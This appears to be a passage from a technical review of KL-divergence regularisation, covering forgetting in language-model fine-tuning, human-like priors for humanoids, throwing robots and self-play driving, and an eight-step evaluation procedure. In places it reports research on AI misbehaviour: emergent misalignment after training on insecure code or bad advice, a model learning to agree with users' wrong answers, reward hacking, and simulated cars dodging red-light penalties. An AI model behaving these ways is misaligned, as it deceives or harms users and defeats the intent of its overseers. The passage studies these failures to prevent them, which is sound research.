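A later test gave even weaker support. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, fine-tuned models on documents containing new facts. With synthetic news articles, the correlations between KL divergence and forgetting ranged from 0.22 to 0.54. With biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative. Each correlation was also based on six points. On this evidence, KL divergence on the new task can distinguish a training method that causes little forgetting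 from one that causes a lot, but it does not reliably show which of two similar models has forgotten more.

### Staying close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in several ways, and both teams tried to isolate the one that affects forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four algorithms on the chemistry task. Two trained on the model's current outputs and two on fixed answers, and one of each pair also learned from wrong answers. Learning from wrong answers made little difference, but the two algorithms trained on current outputs forgot less and reached the same accuracy as the others with a much smaller divergence.

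Chen and colleagues tested the explicit KL penalty by running GRPO with a penalty weight of 0.05 and with no penalty. Gains and losses were similar in both settings, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. So the penalty was not the main reason that reinforcement learning preserved old abilities.

Their results also show that training on the model's own outputs limits forgetting only if those outputs are reasonably recent. Supervised training on correct answers from the original model still caused severe forgetting. When the team had the model generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent, and accuracy on the new task matched or exceeded the accuracy from training on expert answers. Generating answers once per pass takes less compute than generating them at every step.

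Reinforcement learning's advantage is surprising because its objective favours concentrating on one peak of a target distribution, which might be expected to sacrifice the others. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues where the policy was a single bell curve, moving it to the new task did lose slightly more overlap with the old one under the reinforcement learning objective (0.70) than under the supervised objective (0.64). When the policy had two bell curves, one already covering the old task, overlap fell by 0.12 under the supervised objective, while the old curve stayed largely intact under the reinforcement learning objective. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result for a mixture of two distributions. But when Chen and colleagues moved the new task further away, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too.

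### Penalising drift on the right prompts

The usual penalty compares the two policies on prompts from the new task. A model can stay close to its old behaviour on those and still change a great deal on others. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that a penalty meant to prevent forgetting should use prompts from the old tasks instead. They prove that the loss of average reward on an old task is at most

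B √(K/2)

where B is the range of the reward and K is KL(old ‖ new) over a whole answer, averaged over the old task's prompts. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a K of 0.02 nats limits the loss to 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

The team trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence, from medical questions to financial charts. The table shows the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model. The first column is for each task immediately after training on it, and the second is for all five tasks at the end.

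| Training | Just after learning | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO, KL penalty on the new task | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO, a later relative of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO, the team's method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than supervised training, but it still caused a lot. The ordinary KL penalty raised this model's final accuracy by 3.7 points, though Luo and colleagues found no consistent gain across the three model sizes they tested.

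CPO does not need the old prompts. After each task, it records which weights moved most and penalises further changes to them, on the assumption that the old task is most sensitive to those weights. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters. *RL's Razor* found that the overall size of weight changes predicted forgetting poorly, which is in some tension with this approach, although CPO protects only particular weights and leaves the rest free to change.

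### Reasoning models without the penalty

Many recent reasoning models train without a KL penalty. Two widely used algorithms, DAPO and GSPO, dropped it to let the model learn more, according to Luo and colleagues.

An experiment in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much a regularisation penalty can limit what a model learns. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with GRPO. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% with no penalty, to 87.7% with a penalty weight of 0.1, and to 78.3% with a weight of 0.3. With a weight of 1, it fell below its starting point to 61.3%.

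Dropping the penalty is reasonable if it restrains learning and if training on the model's own outputs already limits forgetting. But that protection can weaken over a series of tasks. Luo and colleagues trained a model with GSPO on the five tasks in the previous table, and its average score on 11 general benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 50.9%. Its score on one set of university-level questions fell from 51.2% to 35.5%.

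Benchmarks that check only final answers also miss damage to the reasoning itself. For example, R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, which DeepSeek countered in R1 with a separate reward.

### When narrow training causes broad harm

Forgetting can affect a model's conduct as well as its skills. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that language models trained to write insecure code without telling the user sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. One possible explanation is that narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training.

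Kaczér and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty towards the original model prevents misalignment. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on subtly harmful code or on legal, medical or security advice, then asked it general questions. At a strength of λ = 0.1, the penalty reduced misaligned answers by more than 90% on all four datasets. The table shows the effect of different penalty strengths for the medical data.

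| λ | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% |

The last column shows how well the model learned its training data, which here was bad medical advice. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model would like to eliminate general misalignment while still letting the model learn the customer's task. With this penalty, the model began to learn the task less well before the general misalignment had disappeared.

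The penalty impaired learning much more when a harmless task contradicted what the model already knew. In one test, the plus and multiplication signs swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% accuracy, while fine-tuning with the penalty reached zero. The penalty did no harm when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, because this new knowledge did not conflict with the prior. Accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

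Kaczér and colleagues got better overall results by mixing in ordinary data equal to 5% of the training set. They chose examples that the aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did, and left out refusals. This reduced general misalignment by 94% on average without impairing learning. But 11% to 15% of the model's general answers were incoherent, compared with about 2% or less under the KL penalty. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the penalty also prevented misalignment better than the added data did on three of the four datasets. Most of these results come from single runs.

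In *Selective Generalization*, by contrast, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) found that adding about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to the training data was not enough to protect a model that was learning bad medical advice. Applying the KL penalty only to those examples worked better than mixing them in, and better than several more elaborate methods, although some trade-off between learning and alignment remained.

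Someone else had written the example answers, so copying them taught the model that dataset's habits, whereas the penalty kept it close to its own earlier behaviour. The quality of the examples probably matters too, since mixing worked better with a more varied safety dataset.

The examples also have to be close to the behaviour at risk. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small model on greatest common divisor problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right. The model also learned to agree with wrong answers. Examples of correcting users on the same kind of problem prevented the model from agreeing with wrong answers on those problems, but examples from more distant subjects did not.

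A penalty applied during one round of training may not protect the model afterwards. Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues' finding that broad misalignment appears after only a little further training without the penalty.

### Adding a skill without losing others

If a program can check the answers, reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs is the natural first choice. Both no KL penalty and a small one are worth trying, because the penalty helps some models more than others. If the designer has only a set of example answers, the model can often write its own, and the designer can train on the correct ones, replacing them with new ones after each pass through the data. This works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. A model that cannot yet perform the skill at all needs outside examples, and the risk that it will forget existing abilities is higher.

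Raw documents don't come with a reward or answers to train on. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared several ways to teach a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the contents of 5,000 synthetic news articles. LoRA, one of the methods in the table, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

| Training | Questions on the news | Following instructions | Hard mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
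| Before training | 15.5% | 80.7% | 49.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 40.9% | 65.8% | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 40.1% | 69.8% | 27.6% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 35.6% | 75.9% | 43.5% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate chosen to limit forgetting | 36.3% | 76.7% | 45.2% |
| DiSC, learning rate chosen to limit forgetting | 44.2% | 77.7% | 44.3% |

The KL penalty, applied to the news articles themselves, recovered little. Tuning the learning rate recovered far more, so it makes sense to do that before adding anything complicated. DiSC, the team's own method, uses a frozen copy of the model as a teacher, which reads the start of an article and predicts the next sentence. The student learns to make the same predictions without seeing the start, so it has to store the information in its weights.

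A designer who uses a penalty to protect old abilities should compute it on prompts that exercise those abilities. A few hundred varied prompts may be enough, with the frozen original model supplying the target probabilities. Choosing prompts this way also leaves the model free to change on the new task, which matters most when the new skill conflicts with its earlier behaviour.

The abilities a model acquired last usually need the most protection. In three of the four models that Padmanabhan and colleagues tested, skills that had improved more after pretraining also declined more under fine-tuning, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.98. Instruction following, mathematics and programming declined most, while general knowledge often barely changed. A designer who can include only a few protective prompts should therefore choose ones that cover skills from the latest rounds of training, including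 safety.

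## Weighing naturalness against task performance

Holding a policy close to a behaviour prior can raise its task score, leave it unchanged, or lower it. The score can rise because training rarely finds the best policy. If it always did, an unrestricted policy would score at least as high, since unrestricted training could also find the regularised policy. The score can fall because the prior discourages some ways of earning reward, but the people who asked for the behaviour may not consider it worse, since a written reward seldom covers everything they want.

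### A humanoid that scores less and looks better

Tirinzoni and colleagues compared FB-CPR with TD3, a standard algorithm that used no human recordings and trained a new policy from scratch for each task. The tasks were 45 written rewards, for movements such as jumping or moving forwards, and 50 target poses. The comparison also included the older method ASE and a planner that tries out actions in the simulator before choosing one.

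| Method | Motion capture | New training for each task | Average reward | Poses reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | No | Yes | 250 | 98% |
| Planner | No | No | 179 | 73% |
| FB-CPR, larger model | Yes | No | 180 | 66% |
| FB-CPR | Yes | No | 152 | 48% |
| ASE | Yes | No | 106 | 22% |

FB-CPR earned 61% of TD3's reward. A larger version, with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million, earned 72%.

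Fifty people compared video clips of FB-CPR and TD3 on the same tasks. On the reward tasks, they found FB-CPR more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. They also judged that the two succeeded about equally often, so the missing 39% of the reward made little difference to whether people thought the humanoid had done the task. On the poses, they found FB-CPR more human-like in 69% of cases and TD3 in 6%. TD3 still succeeded more often on the poses, and it tended to reach them faster but with rougher movements.

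Naturalness does not explain the whole 39% gap. Some of the gap arises because FB-CPR turns a new reward into behaviour in about ten seconds, with no further training. The comparison also used TD3's best result from five training runs but FB-CPR's average over five. The planner used no human data and still fell 29% short of TD3, so a gap of that size can arise without any pressure to look human. The larger FB-CPR model closed more than a quarter of the 39% gap while keeping its motion prior.

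It would be fairer to compare the same algorithm trained with and without the prior. The forward-backward method inside FB-CPR is unsuitable for this comparison because it barely works without its regulariser. Training TD3 with and without a motion prior would better show how much task performance a specialist policy loses.

### A robot that throws and catches

Zhou, You and Wang (2025), in *DyDexHandover*, varied the strength of the penalty directly. Their simulated humanoid throws an object with its right hand and catches it with its left. A person first controlled the right arm remotely to demonstrate some throws, and a network learned to imitate them. That network became the prior for the throwing arm. The catching arm had none. The throwing policy maximises

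(1 − λ) × task objective − λ × KL divergence

so λ = 0.2 gives the penalty a quarter of the task's weight.

With λ at zero, the policy succeeded most often during training, but it did so through unnatural throws. Success fell as λ rose because the policy explored less. Zhou and colleagues chose 0.2 as a compromise. They then tested the finished policies on the nine training objects and on nine new ones, such as a bottle and a sugar box.

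| λ | Training objects caught | New objects that reached the palm | New objects caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 65% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 92% | 75% |

The performance loss seen during training had disappeared by the final test, and the human-like thrower did much better with new objects. In both rows the left hand held on to roughly four in five of the objects that reached its palm, so nearly all the improvement came from the throw. This fits Zhou and colleagues' explanation that a human-like throw sends the object along a more curved path, which makes its landing point easier to predict. The unregularised policy had found throws that worked for nine particular shapes.

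The prior was added to help the robot handle new objects, but results for new objects are given only at a strength of 0.2. That value was chosen based on success in training and how the throws looked, so a different one might generalise better. At 0.2, the robot caught the long cone 98% of the time but the bottle only 40%.

### Driving among recorded people

Driving is a harder test because success depends on what other people do. In self-play, every car in the simulator follows the same policy, so the policy adapts to copies of itself and may learn conventions that no human driver shares. For example, cars rewarded only for reaching their destinations safely could learn to drive on either side of the road.

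Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, kept a self-play driving policy close to a prior trained on 30 minutes of human driving. They tested the policy with and without this regularisation in 10,000 new traffic scenes, both among copies of itself and among cars that replayed the recorded movements of real drivers. Regularisation lowered the collision rate from 8.9% to 6.4% among copies and from 27.3% to 14.7% among recorded drivers. Among recorded drivers, the regularised policy also reached its goal more often (76% against 67%) but left the road slightly more often (9.3% against 7.0%).

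Both policies were poor drivers by current standards, partly because a slow simulator had limited training to 200 scenes. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with up to 50,000 scenes and about 63 years of simulated driving. The reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. In the table, a trip succeeds if the car reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road. The last row shows SMART, a large model trained only to imitate. Realism measures how closely the driving matches recorded trips, from 0 to 1.

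| Training | Human data | Successful trips among recorded drivers | At-fault collisions among recorded drivers | Off-road among recorded drivers | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with prior | 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | – |
| Self-play with prior | 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.725 |
| Self-play with prior | 30 hours | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% | – |
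| Imitation alone | 52 days | 65.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.755 |

Regularising the self-play policy toward a prior trained on thirty minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds and left the share of successful trips almost unchanged. The prior alone succeeded in only 37% of its trips among recorded drivers, so self-play must have corrected most of its mistakes. A prior trained on ten minutes of driving was even worse, and regularising toward it lowered the policy's success rate somewhat.

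The drawback is that the car goes off-road more often. The combined rate of collisions and off-road accidents fell only from 2.7% to 2.1%, a much smaller improvement than for collisions alone. But the collisions did become milder. The share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

The regularised cars also took longer, averaging 6.4 seconds per trip against 3.8. Whether that is a drawback depends on what the designer wanted. Training discounted later rewards, so the unregularised cars learned to hurry without being explicitly rewarded for speed. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that people want to arrive on time, not as early as possible. Some of the safety improvement may come from slower driving, which a speed penalty could also have produced.

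The prior's advantage is clearest when the other cars behave like people. On the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the prior reduced at-fault collisions with recorded drivers from 4.9% to 2.6%. When the other cars instead used a simple rule for following the car ahead, at-fault collisions fell less, from 3.8% to 2.8%, and about 89% of trips succeeded with or without the prior.

A better prior can make the driving more realistic, but the effect is limited. In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) used a large imitation model as the prior and raised realism from 0.710 to 0.741, compared with 0.716 for their version of Cornelisse and Vinitsky's method. A much weaker prior, which scored 0.636 itself, still produced a policy that scored 0.732.

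Realism scores need careful interpretation. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a simulated car lost marks for driving straight on, which was legal, because the recorded driver had turned into a car park. Policies also score better if they reproduce crashes or road departures that appear in the recordings only because of sensor noise. A high score doesn't prove competence either. SMART had the highest realism in the table, but it failed a third of its trips among recorded drivers and left the road in more than half of its trips among copies of itself.

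### What self-play achieves without human data

The best argument against needing human recordings comes from Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues used it to train one policy over 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). The policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks without training on any of their data. On one benchmark it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The team reviewed these collisions and judged that the policy had caused and could have avoided only five.

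Those figures can't be compared with the at-fault rates in the table above. The other cars in that benchmark followed recorded routes but could brake for traffic, whereas replayed drivers don't react at all. The two teams also assigned fault differently.

Gigaflow also builds a good deal of human convention into its reward. Its cars lose reward for running red lights and stop signs and for harsh acceleration, and gain it for staying centred and aligned in their lane. Each car has different random weights on these terms, so the policy learns to cope with both cautious and reckless neighbours. This reward is closer to the hand-written priors described earlier than to training without any information about ordinary driving. Cornelisse and colleagues, whose own training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card, count nine separately tuned reward terms in Gigaflow. Their experiments compare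 a human prior with a bare reward, so they do not show that the prior would beat a reward engineered this carefully.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports self-play runs of 100 billion steps, with a simple reward and with one that added comfort and lane-keeping. Scale alone did not close the gap between how well a policy drove among copies of itself and how well it drove among rule-based traffic. According to the paper, Gigaflow solved this problem by varying the reward weights.

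Policies can exploit gaps in the wording of written conventions. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed much of Gigaflow's recipe on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised cars for crossing it. Some cars learned to swing into the oncoming lane and drive around the line. On a benchmark where Gigaflow scored 93 out of 100, their better policy scored 30. The result shows how much depends on details that a human prior would partly cover, since people very rarely dodge a red light this way. It doesn't show that the approach must fail, because their networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's, and Gigaflow itself hardly ever ran a red light.

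Some conventions are hard to state as rules. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general rule for deciding whether a car has given way at a stop line, so they could not reward giving way. In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, there were no crashes, but the car with priority gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one encounter. Sisask and colleagues suggest learning such behaviour from human data.

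### When the prior helps and when it gets in the way

A prior improves performance when it leads to good behaviour that training would otherwise miss. The humanoid had to be shown how to stay upright before it could learn much else. The thrower and the cars had to choose among solutions. Several kinds of throw caught the training objects, and several conventions kept copies of the same car from colliding, but only the human version still worked when the objects or the other drivers changed. In chess and Go, a moderate pull towards human moves also went together with stronger play than imitation alone.

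Regularisation reduces task performance only slightly when the natural solution is nearly as good as the best one. The cars, for example, completed about as many trips with the 30-minute prior as without it. The remaining loss often comes from a faulty prior. In Cornelisse and Vinitsky's data, replaying the recorded drivers' actions in the simulator took cars off the road more than 12% of the time, mostly because of noise. Their trained policy avoided much of this error, but it left the road more often as the penalty grew.

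The prior harms task performance when people do not use the better solution, or when the recordings leave it out. The AMP character whose motion data contained only walking could not reach its faster target speeds. In a driving example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a car starts close to the edge of the road. A policy trained by self-play slowed down and steered back into its lane, while one trained by imitation drifted off the road. Good drivers seldom get into that position, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from it. Regularised self-play would visit such states, but the prior would be a poor guide there, and a strong penalty would keep the policy close to it.

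The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence also affects how strongly a penalty discourages unusual solutions. Chang and colleagues put the policy first, which is the usual order, while Zhou and colleagues and both of the human-regularised driving papers put the prior first. Suppose people choose some manoeuvre once in a million times, and a policy chooses it half the time and otherwise behaves like the prior. The divergence is 6.2 nats with the policy first but only 0.7 nats with the prior first, because the policy still does everything people do, just half as often. Putting the prior first therefore leaves more room for solutions people rarely use, but the divergence grows without limit as the policy's probability of choosing the human behaviour approaches zero.

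### Whether machines should behave like people

Some would say that human-likeness is the wrong target for a machine that could do better. People drive tired, react slowly and misjudge gaps, and a faithful imitation would reproduce these faults. Self-play has produced superhuman play in chess, Go and several other games without human examples. If the aim is fewer accidents, it seems perverse to penalise a car for driving in a way that no person could manage.

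The usual argument for keeping driving policies natural is that a car shares the road with people who have to predict what it will do. A strong chess move is strong against any opponent, but a manoeuvre on the road is safe only if others respond as expected. Cornelisse and Vinitsky note that cars trained among copies of themselves may drive much closer together than human reaction times allow. Their unregularised policy's collision rate tripled when recorded drivers replaced its copies, as one would expect if it had relied on partners that behaved as it did. In Diplomacy, where players also have to anticipate one another, the agent trained without human data did far worse against people than the human-regularised agents did.

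This evidence is indirect. A recorded driver cannot brake or swerve in response to the policy's car, so the test is harsh on any car that turns up where the original car was not, even if a real driver would have adjusted easily. Neither driving study tested its policy on a road with people. The reply also supports only predictability, which is narrower than human-likeness. A car can be predictable because it keeps to the centre of its lane and obeys the lights, and Gigaflow's cars learned to do both from a written reward.

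Still, the case for following human conventions seems strong wherever someone else has to react. In Sisask and colleagues' tests, when a pedestrian was walking over a crossing, the car passed behind them 71% of the time, drove across in front 15% of the time, and stopped only 14% of the time. Passing behind may be efficient and may never hurt anyone, but the pedestrian can't know that the car will miss them.

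The same argument is no reason to copy human reaction times or lapses of attention, because nobody relies on a driver being slow to brake. It is also weaker for a robot that works alone behind a fence, where an odd but efficient movement may bother no one as long as it doesn't damage the machine. A designer can account for this by building the prior from recordings of how people give way, signal their intentions and leave room for one another. The prior can then constrain the policy less in emergencies, where the recordings are of little use.

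## Testing whether the regularisation works

Testing a regularised policy only in simulation can make useful penalties look useless. When Li and colleagues removed BFM-Zero's six physical penalties, the real robot became highly unstable, but the scores in simulation barely changed and some improved.

The simulated scores missed the problem partly because they measure something else. The tracking error, for example, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the robot's 29 joint angles and their targets. Suppose this error is 0.80, and both ankles then rock from side to side by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). The error rises only to about 0.81, but a real robot might lose its footing.

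The procedure below has eight steps, and most of those that need few resources come first. Designers should write down the pass criteria before they see any results, because it is tempting to loosen a threshold that a promising policy has narrowly missed.

### 1. Compare the policy with its prior

The first test should compare the trained policy with the prior on a measure that was not used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues report the prior's true reward alongside that of every trained policy, and count a policy as reward hacking when its true reward falls below the prior's. A policy passes if it beats the prior by more than the usual difference between training runs, and fails if only the proxy reward has risen. If the prior is a set of recordings rather than a runnable policy, the designer can score the recordings or a policy trained only to imitate them.

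A median over several runs can hide a failed run. In the traffic problem, one of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties (KL divergence over states alone) had a median true reward of −1.34 thousand over five runs, well above the prior's −2.28 thousand, but the standard deviation was 22.6 thousand. Four runs at the median and a fifth between −52 and −58 thousand would produce that spread. Training with no penalty scored −57 thousand, so one of the five runs may have hacked the reward completely. It is safer to report every run and to deploy only the network that passed the tests.

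A measure also stops being independent once designers optimise for it. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward in their language model test, but they did not train a policy on it because they had found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimisation. Picking the best of many policies by their held-out score also optimises for that score, though more weakly, so it makes sense to save one measure for the final decision.

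### 2. Train a control without the regulariser

The control should use the same algorithm, reward, training time and number of runs as the regularised policy, but with the penalty set to zero. The regulariser passes if the control is clearly worse on the held-out measure or on naturalness. If the control does as well on both, the regulariser has had no useful effect in the situations tested. If a system has several regularisers, as BFM-Zero does, each needs its own control.

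Sometimes the unregularised control learns almost nothing, as happened with FB-CPR, BFM-Zero's predecessor. That shows the regulariser helps training, but gives little evidence about how it affects a competent policy. A control with a very weak penalty would be more informative.

BFM-Zero's control looked fine until it ran on the robot. A control therefore has to go through the same test stages as the policy it checks, including hardware. The hardware test needs a harness and an emergency stop, because an unstable robot can hurt someone or break itself.

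### 3. Plot task score against naturalness

Each regularisation strength gives one point on a plot of task score against naturalness. The designer can discard any strength that does worse than another on both. The method fails if no strength meets the thresholds for task score and naturalness. It passes if several neighbouring strengths meet them, because a single success between two failures is probably luck.

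Laidlaw and colleagues' plots of true reward against strength show the full range over runs as well as the median.

The best point on such a plot usually looks better than it is. If ten regularisation strengths are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. New training runs at the chosen strength give a fairer estimate.

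The plot should also separate different kinds of task. FB-CPR earns 61% of TD3's reward on average, but Tirinzoni and colleagues' detailed results show that the share varies greatly by kind of task.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | FB-CPR's reward as a share of TD3's |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 2 | 89% |
| Moving upright | 8 | 87% |
| Sitting, lying and similar poses | 6 | 71% |
| Moving in a low crouch | 4 | 67% |
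| Raising the arms | 9 | 57% |
| Crawling | 8 | 48% |
| Rotating | 6 | 40% |
| Jumping | 1 | 38% |
| Handstand | 1 | 16% |

A designer who needs a robot to stand and walk could accept this policy, while one who needs it to crawl probably could not.

### 4. Record the divergence and where it occurs

Suppose two policies each diverge from the prior by 20 nats over an episode of 200 steps. One adds about 0.1 nats at every step, while the other adds 18 nats in the first ten steps and very little afterwards. Both average 0.1 nats per step, but the second may have switched to a different kind of behaviour, as the silent teacher did.

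A plot of the running total shows the difference. A policy passes if the total stays within its limit and any bursts come where the task requires a decision, such as turning towards a target. It fails if an early burst leads into a long stretch of behaviour to which the prior assigns high probability but which a person would find strange. Someone should watch the episodes with the largest totals and the largest bursts, because this takes little time and often reveals the cause.

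As the insulin example showed, the designer should compare states as well as actions.

The episodes must also be long enough. The reward scores for FB-CPR and BFM-Zero come from ten-second episodes, but a slow change in posture might not show in that time. A robot that will work for an hour at a time therefore needs some hour-long tests.

### 5. Measure naturalness with an independent judge

A high final naturalness score from the discriminator used in training does not prove that the movement is natural, because the policy may have exploited the discriminator's errors, as it can with any learned reward. The discriminator also cannot detect faults that its inputs do not capture. For Liu and Lau's walker, those inputs were five measurements of gait.

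A discriminator output of 0.5 is ambiguous. An ideal discriminator gives it when the policy matches the recordings, but so does a useless one that cannot tell any two movements apart. Li and colleagues plot the discriminator's reward during training and note that a lower value means the policy fools the discriminator better. By the formulas in their paper, fooling the discriminator raises the reward, so the plot may have its sign reversed. They also show the earth mover's distance between the policy's poses and the recordings. This distance is better evidence because the policy does not train on it directly, although the program does use it to choose which clips to practise.

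One remedy is to freeze the policy and train a new discriminator on recordings and episodes that were not used in earlier training. On equal numbers of both, 50% accuracy means the new network has found no difference, while 75% accuracy means the total variation distance between the two sets is at least 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. The network may be detecting flaws in the recordings, so the designer should also check how well it separates the control from the recordings.

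Two reasonable measures can still rank methods differently. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained a separate policy for each recorded motion, using two existing methods, Goal-GAIL and PHC. Goal-GAIL's policies had a smaller earth mover's distance from the recordings (1.08 against 1.14), but they followed only 22% of the motions successfully, compared with 94% for PHC's. The distance ignores timing, whereas a policy counted as successful only if it stayed close to the motion throughout.

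The policy passes this step if it scores closer to ordinary behaviour than the control does on at least two measures not used in training. It fails if it improves only on the training discriminator.

### 6. Run blind human comparisons

Human raters can notice oddities that nobody thought to measure. Researchers usually show them two clips of the same task, one from the regularised policy and one from the control, and ask which looks more natural. Raters should also be asked separately whether each attempt succeeded, since the two answers can differ, as they did for FB-CPR's poses.

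*Task Tokens* (2025), a paper on simulated characters, describes two simple precautions: shuffling the order of the methods in every question and filming them all from similar angles. Raters chose among three clips, so a method would win a third of the time by chance, rather than half the time as it would with two clips.

Video-generation researchers have developed stricter checks. *Event-Driven Video Generation* (2026) used 120 raters, with five judging each comparison. It repeated some pairs with left and right swapped, and dropped any rater who contradicted themselves on two or more of the repeats. It also used the first video generated for each prompt to avoid picking flattering examples. A robotics team can do this by deciding which episodes to use before filming them.

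Hiding the systems' names from raters may not make a test blind. *Video2World* (2026) hid both the names and the automatic scores, but notes that raters recruited internally might already have known the outputs. An engineer who has watched a robot for months can probably recognise its walk, so outside raters are better.

Raters may prefer the regularised policy to the control even though both look strange. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) therefore includes clips of people. In the first test, evaluators try to pick the human clip from a pair. If they succeed only half the time, they cannot tell the policy from a person. In the second, they compare clips in a small tournament that ranks each clip by its share of wins.

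The policy passes if the whole confidence interval for its share of preferences lies above a threshold of at least 50%, set in advance. It fails if raters prefer the control. If the interval includes the threshold, the test needs more pairs.

### 7. Test situations outside the prior's data

Li and colleagues tested their policy with different physics and tasks from those used in training. During training, they randomised the simulator's physics, varying the mass of each body part by up to 5%, moving the centre of mass by up to 2 centimetres and pushing the robot at up to half a metre per second. They then moved the policy to a second simulator, MuJoCo, and gave it 175 motions and ten poses from AMASS that it had not trained on.

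| Test | Tracking error | Reward | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training simulator, fixed physics (separate model with full information) | 1.07 | 299 | 1.03 |
| Training simulator, randomised physics | 1.10 | 222 | 1.14 |
| Second simulator, familiar motions and poses | 1.08 | 207 | 1.10 |
| Second simulator, new motions and poses | 1.03 | 207 | 1.47 |

The second simulator changed each score by less than 7%. Tracking error was slightly lower on the new motions than on the familiar ones, but Li and colleagues warn that the two sets may differ in difficulty, so this does not show that the policy handles unfamiliar motions better. A specialist trained for each new task gives a baseline for difficulty, as TD3 did for FB-CPR. In one crawling position, FB-CPR earned 90% of TD3's reward for staying still, but only 8% for moving at 2 metres per second.

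Averages can also hide occasional failures. BFM-Zero converts each reward into a behaviour using a random sample of past states, so repeating the conversion can give a different behaviour. When the reward was for standing still, a few of the resulting behaviours performed very poorly. A user might get one of these, so a test report should include the worst results as well as the mean.

Li and colleagues fixed a 4-kilogram weight to the real robot's torso and told it to stand on one leg. For a robot 1.3 metres tall, the weight is far more than a 5% change. The robot lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. They then searched for a better version of the instruction, without changing the network, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds.

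A policy passes the test if it does the new task acceptably or fails at it gently, for example by stepping down or sitting. It fails the test if its behaviour becomes violent, or if it keeps copying the prior where that is plainly wrong. Any adjustment made to correct a policy, such as the new instruction for the weighted robot, needs its own test.

### 8. Deploy in stages

Many robotics teams test in a second simulator before they use hardware. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026), for example, trains all its models in IsaacLab, as BFM-Zero did, and evaluates them in MuJoCo. BFM-Zero shows how much can still change in the move to hardware.

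For a set of motions performed on hardware, the average tracking error was 1.14 on the real robot, 0.80 in simulation with randomised physics and 0.78 in simulation with fixed physics. If the error were spread evenly over the 29 joints, each would be about 12 degrees off on the real robot and 8 or 9 degrees off in simulation. Randomising the physics added 0.02 to the error, and moving to the real robot added another 0.34. The randomisation therefore reproduced little of the difference between simulation and the real robot, at least by this measure.

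Li and colleagues take a milder view of the gap. Some of it may come from their standard settings, which give the policy a look-ahead of eight frames in the target motion in simulation but only three on the robot. The robot could still dance, walk and perform fighting moves, and when it lost its balance it recovered and carried on.

A designer relying on tracking error would thus have drawn the wrong conclusion twice. The error rose by more than 40% on a robot that stayed stable, and in simulation it gave almost no sign that the version without penalties would be unstable. Falls, emergency stops and physical violations are better grounds for a decision on hardware. Li and colleagues describe the instability but report no count of falls, so their experiment shows that the penalties matter but not how much.

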